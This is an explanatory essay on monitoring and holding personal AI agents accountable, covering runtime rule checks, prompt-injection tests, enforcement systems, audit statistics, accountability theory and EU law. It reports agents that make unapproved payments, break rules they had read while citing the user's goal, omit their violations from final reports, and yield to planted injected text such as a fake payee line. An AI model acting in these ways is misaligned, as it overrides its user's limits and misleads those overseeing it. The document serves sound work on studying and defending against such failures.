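| 5. The agent pays P3, a 120-euro subscription | P2 | satisfied | violated |

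After event 3, nothing the agent does can make P2 an unapproved payment, so the verdict on P2 is final. N1 as a whole stays undecided because the agent may still make an unapproved payment, which it does at event 5 with P3. The verdict that the agent breached N1 is also final. Nadia may forgive the breach, but she can't reverse the verdict by approving P3 the next morning, because the agent paid without asking.

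### What a finite trace can settle

N1 has the form "never do X". One forbidden payment shows that the agent broke the rule, but while the agent is still running, no number of correct payments can show that it will never break it. The reverse holds for a rule of the form "do Y eventually". If Nadia tells the agent to get her a refund, the refund shows that it obeyed. Until then, no finite trace can show that it disobeyed, because it could still get the refund later.

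"Undecided" therefore covers two different situations. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a later refinement that splits it into "presumably true" for a prohibition that nobody has broken yet and "presumably false" for a task that nobody has finished yet. These two verdicts are more useful to show a user, although neither is final.

Some rules combine both forms, such as "Every payment must eventually be followed by a receipt", and a monitor can never determine whether they have been kept or broken. It can't report a breach because a missing receipt may still arrive, or confirm compliance because a later payment may never get one. Adding a deadline fixes this. If the receipt must arrive within 24 hours, the monitor can report a breach when that time passes without one.

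Time limits are also useful for permissions in an agent that runs for years, because O accepts an approval of any age. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a rule that data may leave only within 24 hours of the user's consent. Its monitor accepts a transfer 12 hours after consent but reports the same transfer as a violation after 48 hours.

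### What the log has to contain

A monitor can only use the events in the trace. Kekatos and colleagues tested how much this matters by replaying recorded agent runs through an existing monitor, MonPoly. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as paying, deleting or sending data out. One set of recordings came from AgentDojo, which tests agents against instructions that attackers plant in emails and other content.

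The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs. The false alarms occurred because the user in AgentDojo speaks only once, at the start, so none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval. A rule that flags payments without approval therefore flags every payment, and on banking tasks the rules flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. Approvals can be recorded in other settings, such as τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks where the agent must ask before changing anything. There, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before the change.

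The approval must also match the action. A monitor that checked only for any earlier approval would have accepted P3, because Nadia had approved P2. Kekatos and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact payee and amount, but the recordings lack the information needed to test this.

They could test a related rule, which flags a transfer only if the payee is absent from earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment or similar financial action, this rule cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44 to 24 per cent, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70 per cent. When they planted a line that presented the attacker as a known payee, 94 per cent of the flagged transfers passed. They then changed the monitor to accept a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after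 that, and detection stayed the same. An attacker who controls the account service could still get past this check.

The same applies to N1. An email containing the words "Nadia approves this payment" must not count as her approval, so the monitor has to receive approvals through a channel that incoming text can't imitate.

### Stopping the action in time

A monitor that only reports would tell Nadia about P3 after the money had gone. An enforcement system checks the action before it takes effect, and can block it, ask the user, or have the model try again. *VIGIL* (2026) builds such a system on the reference monitor, an older idea from computer security. A reference monitor is a trusted component that every relevant action must pass through and that the program it controls can't bypass.

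*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which users can write their own rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response. For N1, the trigger would be a payment, the condition would be an amount above 100 euros without an approval, and the response would be to ask Nadia. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which concentrates on the order of actions. Agent-C compares each proposed tool call with the trace so far and, if the call would break a rule, makes the model produce a different call.

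| What the developers measured | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec: hazardous household-robot tasks carried out, by category | 0 to 78.6% | 0% |
| AgentSpec: safe household-robot tasks carried out | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Agent-C: conformance to the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% |
| Agent-C: conformance to the rules, GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% |
| Agent-C: tasks completed within the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.2% |
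| Agent-C: tasks completed within the rules, GPT-5 | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The models in the Agent-C test handled customer service for a shop and an airline. In one case, the rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions, but when a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on PayPal, it tried to send the money there. Newer models may resist better, but the argument for a separate check still holds because the customer's persuasiveness doesn't affect the check's result.

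Agent-C's scores of 100 per cent mainly show that the software works as designed, because it enforces the same formal rules that define conformance. The more informative result is that the agents also completed more tasks. On open-weight models, Kamath and colleagues measured average conformance of 37.8 per cent with no safeguard, 73.8 with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, and 82.3 with AgentSpec. These comparisons are not independent, because Kamath and colleagues developed Agent-C. Wang and colleagues also warn in their survey of agent traces that unreviewed preprints are especially common in work on runtime enforcement, and that the survey's conclusions in that area should be treated with more caution.

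Somebody still has to write the formal rule correctly. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the household robot and reported a precision of 95.6 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent. By those figures, nearly everything the rules stopped was dangerous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the dangerous actions. Elsewhere the paper gives 95.6 per cent as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which contradicts the reported recall, so neither figure is reliable. In a test on self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios.

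### Why N2 is harder

As a formula, N2 is shorter than N1:

for every message m: G not [ send(m) and health(m) ]

The monitor doesn't even need to keep a list. But it can read the amount of a payment directly from the request, and no field in a message says whether it contains health information. Consider three messages that Nadia's agent might send:

- "One guest is allergic to shellfish."
- "Omar can't make Thursday, he'll be at the hospital."
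- "Could we have a table near the lift?"

The allergy is clearly health information. The hospital message reveals health information if Omar is a patient, but not if he is a surgeon, and the request for a table near the lift does so if someone in the party has trouble with stairs. A list of medical words would flag the allergy but miss the table request, and it would flag the hospital message even if Omar works there.

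So a person or a language model has to judge each message. Kekatos and colleagues say their kind of monitor cannot make such judgements. They ran their five rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records in which most of the unsafe cases depend on the content of a text. The rules flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging at random.

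A monitor can still help enforce N2. The judge decides whether the message contains health information, the log records that decision and who made it, and the monitor blocks the message if the answer is yes. The monitor blocks exactly the messages the judge flags, so its accuracy depends on the judge's.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions break N2, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of breaches but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other actions. It would catch about 10 breaches and raise about 200 false alarms.

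- True alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8
- Share of alarms that are right: 9.5 / (9.5 + 199.8) = 4.5 per cent

At 50 actions a day, 10,000 actions take 200 days. Nadia would get about one alarm a day, but only one every three weeks would be genuine. She would probably soon start dismissing them unread, and then the 95 per cent detection rate would be of little use to her.

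Even without a better judge, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms if it checked fewer actions. Most of the agent's actions, such as searching or reading the calendar, send nothing to anyone. If 500 of the 10,000 actions are outgoing messages, a monitor that checks only those raises 0.02 × 490 = 9.8 false alarms, and about half of its alarms are right. This assumes the judge is no worse on messages than on other actions, which may be optimistic, since messages include all the difficult cases.

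How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the monitor does when it flags a message. If it asks Nadia before the agent sends the message, a false alarm takes her a few seconds, whereas she can't take back a disclosure. If it cancels the message without asking, a false alarm might leave the kitchen without a warning about shellfish.

### Auditing a sample

Nadia could also have someone review the log afterwards. Suppose the reviewer draws 300 actions at random and finds no breach. If a share p of all actions were breaches, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

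p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate is therefore about 1 per cent (approximately 3 divided by the sample size). At 50 actions a day, a rate of 1 per cent would mean an average of one breach every two days. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the sample can't rule out one that high.

To lower the bound to one breach a year, the reviewer would need about 55,000 consecutive actions without a breach, or three years of the agent's work. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the model, and the earlier results would be weak evidence of how the new one behaves.

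A random sample also contains few of the actions that matter. If one action in 200 is a payment over 100 euros, a sample of 300 actions will include one or two such payments. For N1, it makes more sense to check every large payment, since there are so few. Random sampling suits N2 better, because a person has to read each message, and the reviewer should draw the sample from outgoing messages only.

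The reviewer should work from the log rather than the agent's own reports. In the *Unfinished-Bench* tests (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), agents that had broken a rule often left the violation out of their final report.

Nadia's log also covers only her own agent's actions. It shows that the restaurant received Omar's medical information, but not what the restaurant did with it. Bonatti and colleagues imagine personal agents that check whether other parties have handled data as agreed. Nadia's agent would need to see some of the restaurant's records to do this.

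### Remembering a preference and acting on it

Real logs may contain no situations where a rule was hard to follow, so testers invent some. Testers can also use invented situations to check whether an agent that can repeat a piece of information acts on it.

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives an example of the problem. A user asks a chatbot to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy, and the chatbot stores the allergy. When the user later asks for a Thai dish, the chatbot recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

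They tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences, 20 for each of 50 invented people. In the conversations, each preference appeared in one of three ways: the user stated it outright, mentioned it in passing, or only behaved in a way that implied it. Every preference then got two tests in separate sessions. The Know test asked about it directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test set a task where it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. GPT-5 graded the answers, and people who checked a sample of its grades largely agreed with one another. The main measure is

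utilisation rate = preferences that passed both tests / preferences that passed the Know test

The best systems acted on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered, averaged over the three ways of expressing a preference. Gemini 3.1 Flash reached 71.9 per cent when the user had stated the preference outright. GPT-4o-mini averaged only 16.3 per cent when it read the whole history in its context window, but 54.6 per cent with Mem0 as its memory system. The rate was lowest for health preferences, followed by those related to therapy and emotions.

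Feng and colleagues also looked for the cause of failure in 722 cases where Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. Giving the model the original conversation along with the task fixed 30.7 per cent of the failures, so the retriever had caused those. In another 53 per cent, the model succeeded only when they stated the preference in plain words. In the remaining 16.2 per cent, it did not follow the preference even then, so a better memory can't fix those failures.

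The exact rates probably don't apply to the agents of late 2026. All twelve memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and the people and conversations were synthetic. The Act test may also be too strict, because an answer passed only if it reflected the preference better than the same model's answer without any memory. If the model would have suggested an indoor picnic anyway, the agent could fail despite doing the right thing. The items tested were also preferences and facts about the user, most of which lack the force of a rule like N2. The design is still useful for rules, because it tests knowing and acting separately. If Nadia asks her agent to recite N2 and it does so perfectly, it has passed only the Know test and may still fail to act on the rule.

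### Reading a rule and breaking it

Lee and colleagues tested whether agents follow explicit rules. They built 97 scenarios, set in seven invented organisations, where the agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a signature. The right response was to do what the rule allowed, stop, and report back. One version put the rule in the user's instruction, and another put it in an internal document that the task pointed to. Software checked whether the agent had touched the protected item, so no judge had to interpret what the agent wrote.

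They also varied how hard the software pushed the agent to finish. In the persistent condition, the agent was told to complete the task and got up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. The table gives average violation rates for 12 open models.

| Where the rule stood | Ordinary run | Persistent run |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

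The agents had usually noticed the rules they broke. In 98.3 per cent of the persistent runs that broke a rule from a document, the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 89 per cent of a sample of these runs, the agent had also written the rule down in its reasoning.

Part of the gap between the two rows may arise because the document required an extra step. The agent had to combine the document's general rule with a separate display showing that it applied to this payment, while the user's instruction named the affected items directly. Lee and colleagues did not test rules in a memory store, but a retrieved memory entry seems closer to the document than to the instruction. If so, the software should include N1 and N2 in the agent's standing instructions for every task instead of relying on the retriever to find them.

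These rates come from situations designed so that obeying the rule had drawbacks, so they don't predict how often Nadia's agent would break a rule in an ordinary week. The models also differed widely. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1 per cent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 per cent. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) likewise found that compliance differed by up to 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.

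*BABA-Bench* (2026) includes a case very close to N2. Its agents act for patients, and in 76 per cent of runs they read a guide that explains when they need consent. Some still submitted a request to release health records before confirming which information the patient was willing to share, and with whom. Among runs that achieved everything the task required, the median first permission breach came 42 per cent of the way through. Checking only the final result would miss many of these breaches.

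### The letter and the purpose of a rule

An agent can follow the wording of a norm and still defeat its purpose. Nadia made N1 to control her larger expenses, but the monitor only compares each payment with 100 euros, so the agent could split a 150-euro bill into two payments of 75 and pass every check. The wording can also be too strict, as when N2 prevents the agent from telling a kitchen about an allergy. Automatically written rules make this worse. When o1 turned a vague guideline against unsafe pouring into an AgentSpec rule, it banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

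The objection is right that a clean record doesn't prove that the agent served Nadia's purpose. But many failures also violate the stated norms. *HINTBench* (2026), a test of agents that go wrong without any attacker, gives the example of a user who sets a hotel budget below 800 yuan and an agent that books a room for 1,200. Checking the price against the budget is enough to catch this, without inferring the user's deeper intentions.

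Better rules can also close some gaps between letter and purpose. Nadia could guard against split payments by limiting the total that the agent may pay to one recipient in a week. Kekatos and colleagues ran a similar rule on their monitor, which reports a violation when an agent operates a device three times within six hours. But each such rule covers only a trick that somebody has thought of.

The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that it is risky to let the agent itself decide what a rule is for and act on that. In the persistent runs they sampled, agents that broke a rule gave the user's goal as the reason in 83 per cent of cases.

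The agent can safely use its judgement about a rule's purpose to be more cautious than the rule's wording requires. If the two payments of 75 euros look like one bill split in two, the agent should ask Nadia, even though neither payment needs her approval on its own.

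## Who answers for the agent, to whom and with what consequences

A monitor can establish that Nadia's agent broke N2 when it told the restaurant about Omar's allergy, but not who owes Omar an explanation or what should happen if the explanation is bad.

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

The definition of accountability used here comes from public administration research. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) asked whether the institutions of the European Union answer to anyone. He complained that "accountability" had come to mean little more than good government, and narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single person, such as a manager.

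Bovens insists that accountability requires possible consequences, because without them the actor is only handing out information, though some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough. The consequences don't have to occur, so a forum that approves of what it hears has still held the actor to account. The forum doesn't need to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish an agency, but they can expose it, and a parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

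Several other notions overlap with accountability.

| Notion | What it concerns | In the dinner example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who brought something about, or had the task of preventing it | Nadia asked for the dinner, and the vendor built an agent that could ignore N2. |
| Liability | Who must pay or make good under the law | A court might order somebody to compensate Omar. |
| Traceability | Whether someone can follow an action back to its sources | The log leads from the message to M1 and M2. |
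| Transparency | Whether outsiders can see how the agent works | The vendor publishes how its agent handles health information. |
| Control | Whether someone can direct the agent's conduct | Nadia withdraws its permission to write to strangers. |
| Accountability | Whether someone must explain their conduct to a party that can judge it, with possible consequences | The vendor has to justify the message before a data-protection authority. |

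Responsibility and transparency can each exist without accountability. Someone who leaves an empty seat between two strangers on a bus may be partly responsible for their later marriage, but nobody will call that person to account for it. Similarly, a vendor can publish everything about its agent without any particular forum ever examining what it published.

### What an accountable agent would need

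Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, asked what software would need in order to play the actor's part. They had in mind agents that act on explicit goals and plans, as CALO did. Such an agent should have five properties:

- it is expectation-aware, so it knows what others expect of it, anticipates questions and sanctions if it fails, and plans accordingly;
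- it is answerable, so it keeps enough information about its past reasoning to answer later questions from a specific party;
- it is argumentative, so that party can challenge its beliefs, plans and norms in a longer dialogue;
- it is meta-cognitive, so it can change its own plans or norms as a result;
- it is value-aware, so it weighs human values when its actions affect people.

They formalise only answerability, although their abstract calls it responsibility. They leave aside the assignment of blame, because that is a job for the party asking the questions. Simplified, their rule is

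if P asks A a question q, and q is within scope S, then A must send a valid reply to q before now + r

Here A is the agent, P is the party entitled to ask, and r is the time allowed for an answer. A further term, d, limits how far back the questions can go. Nadia might set the scope to payments, bookings and messages, and allow a minute for an answer. If she set d at 90 days, the agent would have no duty in October to explain why it wrote M2 in March.

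A reply is valid if its answer follows from the trace of the agent's reasoning and it includes reasons the answer depends on, meaning that the trace would no longer support the answer if those reasons were removed. The trace must include options the agent rejected and plans that failed. If the trace doesn't contain an answer to the question, a valid reply states that.

Suppose Nadia asks whether the agent had any record of an allergy. The agent must cite both M1 and M2, because a reply that cites only M1 is invalid while M2 still supports the same answer. This avoids the mistake of leave-one-out scores, which gave each note a zero. But the definition doesn't limit how many reasons the agent can give, so an agent that returned its entire trace would pass, since nothing would be left to support the answer. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions don't fully determine which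 reasons to give, and they expect a dialogue to determine the rest.

### From explanation to accountability

A vendor might claim that its agent is accountable because it explains everything it does. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The agent explains every one of its actions.
2. Whoever explains all their actions is accountable for them.
3. Therefore the agent is accountable.

Step 2 is false, even if every explanation is faithful. Suppose the agent sends Nadia a true report each evening, and Friday's report includes the message to the restaurant and the reason for it. Omar never receives a report, and Nadia may not read hers. If she does, she may not know whether the agent could have kept Omar safe some other way, so she can't judge its choice. If she decides the choice was wrong and complains, the vendor may ignore her.

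The argument therefore also requires that someone entitled to an explanation receives it and can judge it, and that their judgement can lead to consequences for someone who could have acted differently. The conclusion then follows, but vendors cannot make these two added premises true by improving the agent's explanations.

Jonathan Fox's review of research on human institutions, cited by Cranefield and colleagues, found that access to information doesn't necessarily produce accountability. Fox calls a right to answers "soft" accountability if it isn't backed by consequences and "hard" accountability if it is. The same issue arises with software, which can already check whether a company processes data in line with a policy. In *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination*, Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when the company doesn't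 comply, and how far technology can help hold it to account.

Soft accountability is often sufficient between a person like Nadia and her own assistant. She wants to understand what went wrong and fix the rule rather than punish anyone over a dinner. A good explanation lets her do that, but Omar has no such way to change what the agent does.

### Can software be the actor?

Cranefield and colleagues think that an agent can itself be accountable if its designers make it respond to expected sanctions. A rational agent that expects to answer for a goal will give that goal priority and put more effort into it. A designer could implement a sanction as a number that lowers the value of a plan.

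Bovens doesn't discuss software, but his actors need not be human, since they can be organisations. An organisation, however, has money and a reputation to lose, and is run by people who want to keep them. If Nadia stops her agent from writing to strangers, she gains more control over it, but any loss falls on the vendor. The vendor could also warn the language model, in its instructions, that it will face sanctions for breaking a rule. The warning might improve the model's behaviour, but this effect wouldn't depend on any sanction being carried out.

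Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, look for a person responsible for each of the assistant's actions. Their standard, meaningful human control, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons and has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understands the technology and can reasonably take responsibility for that behaviour. That person need not have been in control at the decisive moment, just as a drunk driver who may have lost control of the car is still responsible for getting into it.

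Nadia could similarly answer for an indefinite permission she gave in March, but only if she understood what it allowed. Kuilman and colleagues require that the people linked to an agent's actions be aware of their responsibility, and a user who clicked through a permissions screen may not be. They also doubt that designers can yet apply the standard to personal assistants, because nobody has settled which tasks and duties such an assistant has.

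For the agents of 2026, the case for holding people and companies accountable is stronger than the case for holding the agents themselves accountable. Software can keep records and answer questions, but the consequences have to fall on someone who wants to avoid them and can change the product.

### Who answers for Friday's dinner

When many people contribute to a result, an outsider can rarely tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and a personal agent has it in an acute form. Suppose the vendor of Nadia's agent rents its language model from one company and its memory system from another. The answerability might then fall like this:

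| Party | What it decided | What it should answer for | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | To save M1 and let the agent write to strangers | Keeping a friend's diagnosis where software could pass it on | Omar |
| Agent's vendor | How the parts fit together, with no check on outgoing messages | The message that broke N2 | Nadia and Omar |
| Model provider | How it trained the model, and when to replace it | Weaknesses in following rules that it knew of and didn't disclose | The vendor and regulators |
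| Memory service | How it summarises, stores and deletes | Errors in M2, and deletions that leave copies | The vendor and Nadia |
| Restaurant | What its staff do with the message | Safe food, and not keeping or spreading the diagnosis | Omar |

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. Judging each contributor by their own part is the fairest, but Omar would have to investigate systems he can't see. Making any one member of the group answer for everything is quick but unjust, since the blame could fall on the restaurant, which only received a message. A forum can also treat an organisation as a single actor, but several are involved here. In the hierarchical model, which is the most practical here, the person at the top answers to the outside world and then calls subordinates to account. The vendor would answer to Nadia and Omar for the whole agent, and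 then pursue the memory service if M2 was at fault.

Companies already work this way internally. In a common kind of responsibility chart, several people may carry out an activity, but only one is accountable for it. The arrangement does give the vendor a reason to blame its suppliers or Nadia's settings, so everyone involved needs a record they can trust.

### A record that can serve as evidence

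The vendor usually holds the agent's log, which may be the main evidence against the vendor. To be useful in a dispute, the log has to be complete, show whether anyone has altered it, and be produced by something other than the agent's model.

A complete log includes the options the agent rejected and the attempts that failed. If the agent considered asking Nadia about the allergy and then didn't, she would want to know. Numbering the entries makes a missing one visible. Actions that were never logged are harder to find, but other people's records, such as a bank statement or the restaurant's inbox, can reveal them.

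A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find a different text with the same fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

h₅ = H(h₄, entry 5)

If the vendor rewrites entry 3, h₃ and every fingerprint after it change. The vendor could recompute the whole chain to hide the change, so somebody else must hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. The software might send one to Nadia's phone every night. She could then detect any later change to entries made before that night. The chain does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

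Lee and colleagues found that agents often leave their own breaches out of their reports, so the program that sends Nadia's messages, rather than the agent, should log each one as it sends it. An outside expert should also be able to read and check the log without the vendor's software.

### The second archive

A log this thorough is a second intimate record of Nadia's life. It shows where she ate, with whom, what she paid and what she considered. In some ways it reveals more than the agent's memory, because it keeps details that the memory has since dropped or summarised. It also records Omar's allergy in a form designed to resist alteration.

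Encryption can reconcile such a log with deletion. The software encrypts the text of each entry with a separate key and computes the fingerprints from the encrypted text. To delete an entry, it destroys that entry's key. Nobody can then read the text, but the chain remains intact. This works only if no other copy of the key or the unencrypted text survives.

After such a deletion, the log could still prove that the agent sent the restaurant a message on Friday evening, but not what the message contained. If Omar has his diagnosis erased before he complains, he may destroy the evidence for his own complaint.

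The agent can also record less from the start. Cranefield and colleagues define a sufficient record as a reduced trace that gives the same answers as the full one to every question within the agreed scope. If Nadia limits the scope to payments and messages, the agent needn't log the restaurants it looked at and rejected. But she has to choose the scope before she knows what will go wrong. If she later suspects that the agent favours restaurants that pay the vendor, she will need a record of the ones it rejected.

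### What European law gives Nadia and Omar

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. Nadia's plans for dinner with a friend probably fall under that exemption, so Omar may have no legal right to make her delete M1. The exemption is narrow. The EU's Court of Justice has refused it to a woman who put details about her colleagues on a public website, and to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street.

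The GDPR does apply to companies that provide the means for household processing, so Omar could ask the vendor to give him access to his data and to erase it. The vendor might answer that it only stores the data on Nadia's behalf, and they would then dispute who the controller is. The right to erasure also has exceptions, including one for data needed for a legal claim.

The GDPR has stronger rules for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, they can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A choice of restaurant is hardly significant enough to qualify, so the rules are more likely to help Nadia when her agent applies for something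 on her behalf and a company's software rejects the application. The Court held in 2023 that even a credit score counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*.

In February 2025, the Court set out what explanation such a person can demand in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which an Austrian court took as a clear sign that the explanation didn't match the facts.

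The Court of Justice decided that:

- CK can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data;
- she must be able to understand which of her data the company used;
- neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible;
- the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining;
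- a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. For these decisions, European law thus requires something close to a faithful explanation and accepts the kind of information a counterfactual test provides. An agent that replied with its entire trace could satisfy Cranefield and colleagues' definition of a valid reply but would not meet the Court's requirement.

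The case also shows how slowly consequences can follow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and the judgment became final. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce it because, in its view, the company had already explained enough. More than five years after the judgment, CK was still in court over its enforcement.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. The affected person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right applies even if a human made the final choice. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.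 A dinner-booking agent is not on the high-risk list. Nadia would have no duties under Article 86 either, because the Act doesn't count private users as deployers, its term for those who use an AI system under their own authority.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it moves the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, because that article is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems. People may find the Article 86 right hard to use until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply.

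### When the agent makes a contract

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal. The principal is bound by acts within the agent's authority, and by acts that the principal's conduct led the other party to believe were authorized. The agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience, and the principal can sue an agent who breaks these duties.

Only half of this applies to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the restaurant booking binds Nadia much as if she had made it herself. The 120-euro subscription from the monitoring example may bind her too, because the shop couldn't have known about N1, though consumer law may let her cancel. But she can't sue the program for failing to follow her instructions.

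Companies have also tried to blame the software. In 2024, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger misleading advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The chatbot acted for the airline, so the ruling doesn't settle who pays when a customer's own agent makes a mistake. Nadia's claim against the vendor would depend heavily on the contract the vendor wrote and on any consumer law that overrides it.

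### Who has the last word in a companion agent

AI companions, chatbots that people keep as friends or partners, increasingly have the same memory, timers and tools as other personal agents. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined how developers configure them and how users set limits on them. They inspected the code of 12 open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants, and interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Nine of the women described their agents as romantic partners.

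The code revealed large differences in what decides whether an agent may send a message that nobody asked for.

| Project | What decides |
|---|---|
| Miru, a companion | The program checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers the message. |
| Sentient, an assistant | The program holds notifications back during quiet hours. |
| GAIA, an assistant | Written instructions tell the model to end a mistaken background run without notifying the user, but no code enforces them. |
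| dylan-heartbeat, a companion | The program sends whatever the model writes unless the model outputs a specific marker for "no action". |

An unwanted message looks the same to the user whatever its cause. In Miru or Sentient, the developer's checks missed a situation. In GAIA, the model failed to follow its instructions, and in dylan-heartbeat, the system may be working as designed. A user who can't tell these causes apart doesn't know whom to ask for an explanation.

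Agents vary as much in how they handle refusals. If a user turns down a game with the companion N.E.K.O, the program waits longer before the next invitation. Miru writes the user's responses to its earlier messages into its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows the user this record.

The interviews suggest that responsibility can also get lost when users credit the agent with decisions. One woman had programmed her companion to wake up at set times, and once it looked up a school she had once regretted not attending. She was moved. She knew that the waking was programmed, but she felt that the companion had decided what to do with the time. Feng, Xiao and Shen argue that people may come to see a result as the agent's own decision even though developers, users and the model produced it together. Participants also tended to set firm limits after an agent had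 done damage. One gave her agent read-only access to files only after it had modified some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection.

They propose "protective visibility". Users need not read an agent's diary, but they should always be able to inspect and correct the records about themselves, and to inspect any action with consequences for others, such as a purchase or a message to a third party. This would be a sensible scope for a log because it spares the user part of the second archive. In the dinner example, it covers the message to the restaurant but doesn't clearly cover M1, a record about Omar.

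The study also finds that regulators are focusing on the wrong issue. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots is largely about making sure users know they are dealing with AI, which the women in the study already knew. What the agent stores, when it may make contact, and whether it must respect a refusal matter more.

The study is limited because Feng, Xiao and Shen read the code without running it, could not examine commercial products, and drew all ten women from one social media platform. It also documents something closer to control than to accountability in Bovens's sense. A woman who builds her own companion both configures it and is the only one who can judge the result. One participant connected her agent to email so that it could write to pen pals in private, and those pen pals could complain only to her.

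### Should users answer to their agents?

Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), from a Munich university, Google and Google DeepMind, argue in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* that users should also be accountable to their agents. They propose that an agent's help should depend partly on how its user behaves, for three reasons. An agent that accepts anything may let its user come to harm, for instance by never mentioning the user's heavy drinking. People who can abuse an agent without resistance may start to treat other people the same way. And an uncritical agent may help its user harm someone else.

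They suggest three kinds of response. *Distancing* means a cooler tone or more basic help, *disengaging* means refusing a request, and *discouraging* means giving corrective feedback or asking the user to reflect. The agent should usually start with a mild response and go further only if the behaviour is serious or continues.

The argument is most convincing where third parties need protection. If Nadia quarrelled with Omar and asked her agent to tell his employer about his health, a refusal would protect Omar, who has no say over the agent. The claim that rudeness to software spreads to people needs better evidence. Lange and colleagues present it as a risk, report no experiment of their own, and call for empirical work on when such responses are appropriate.

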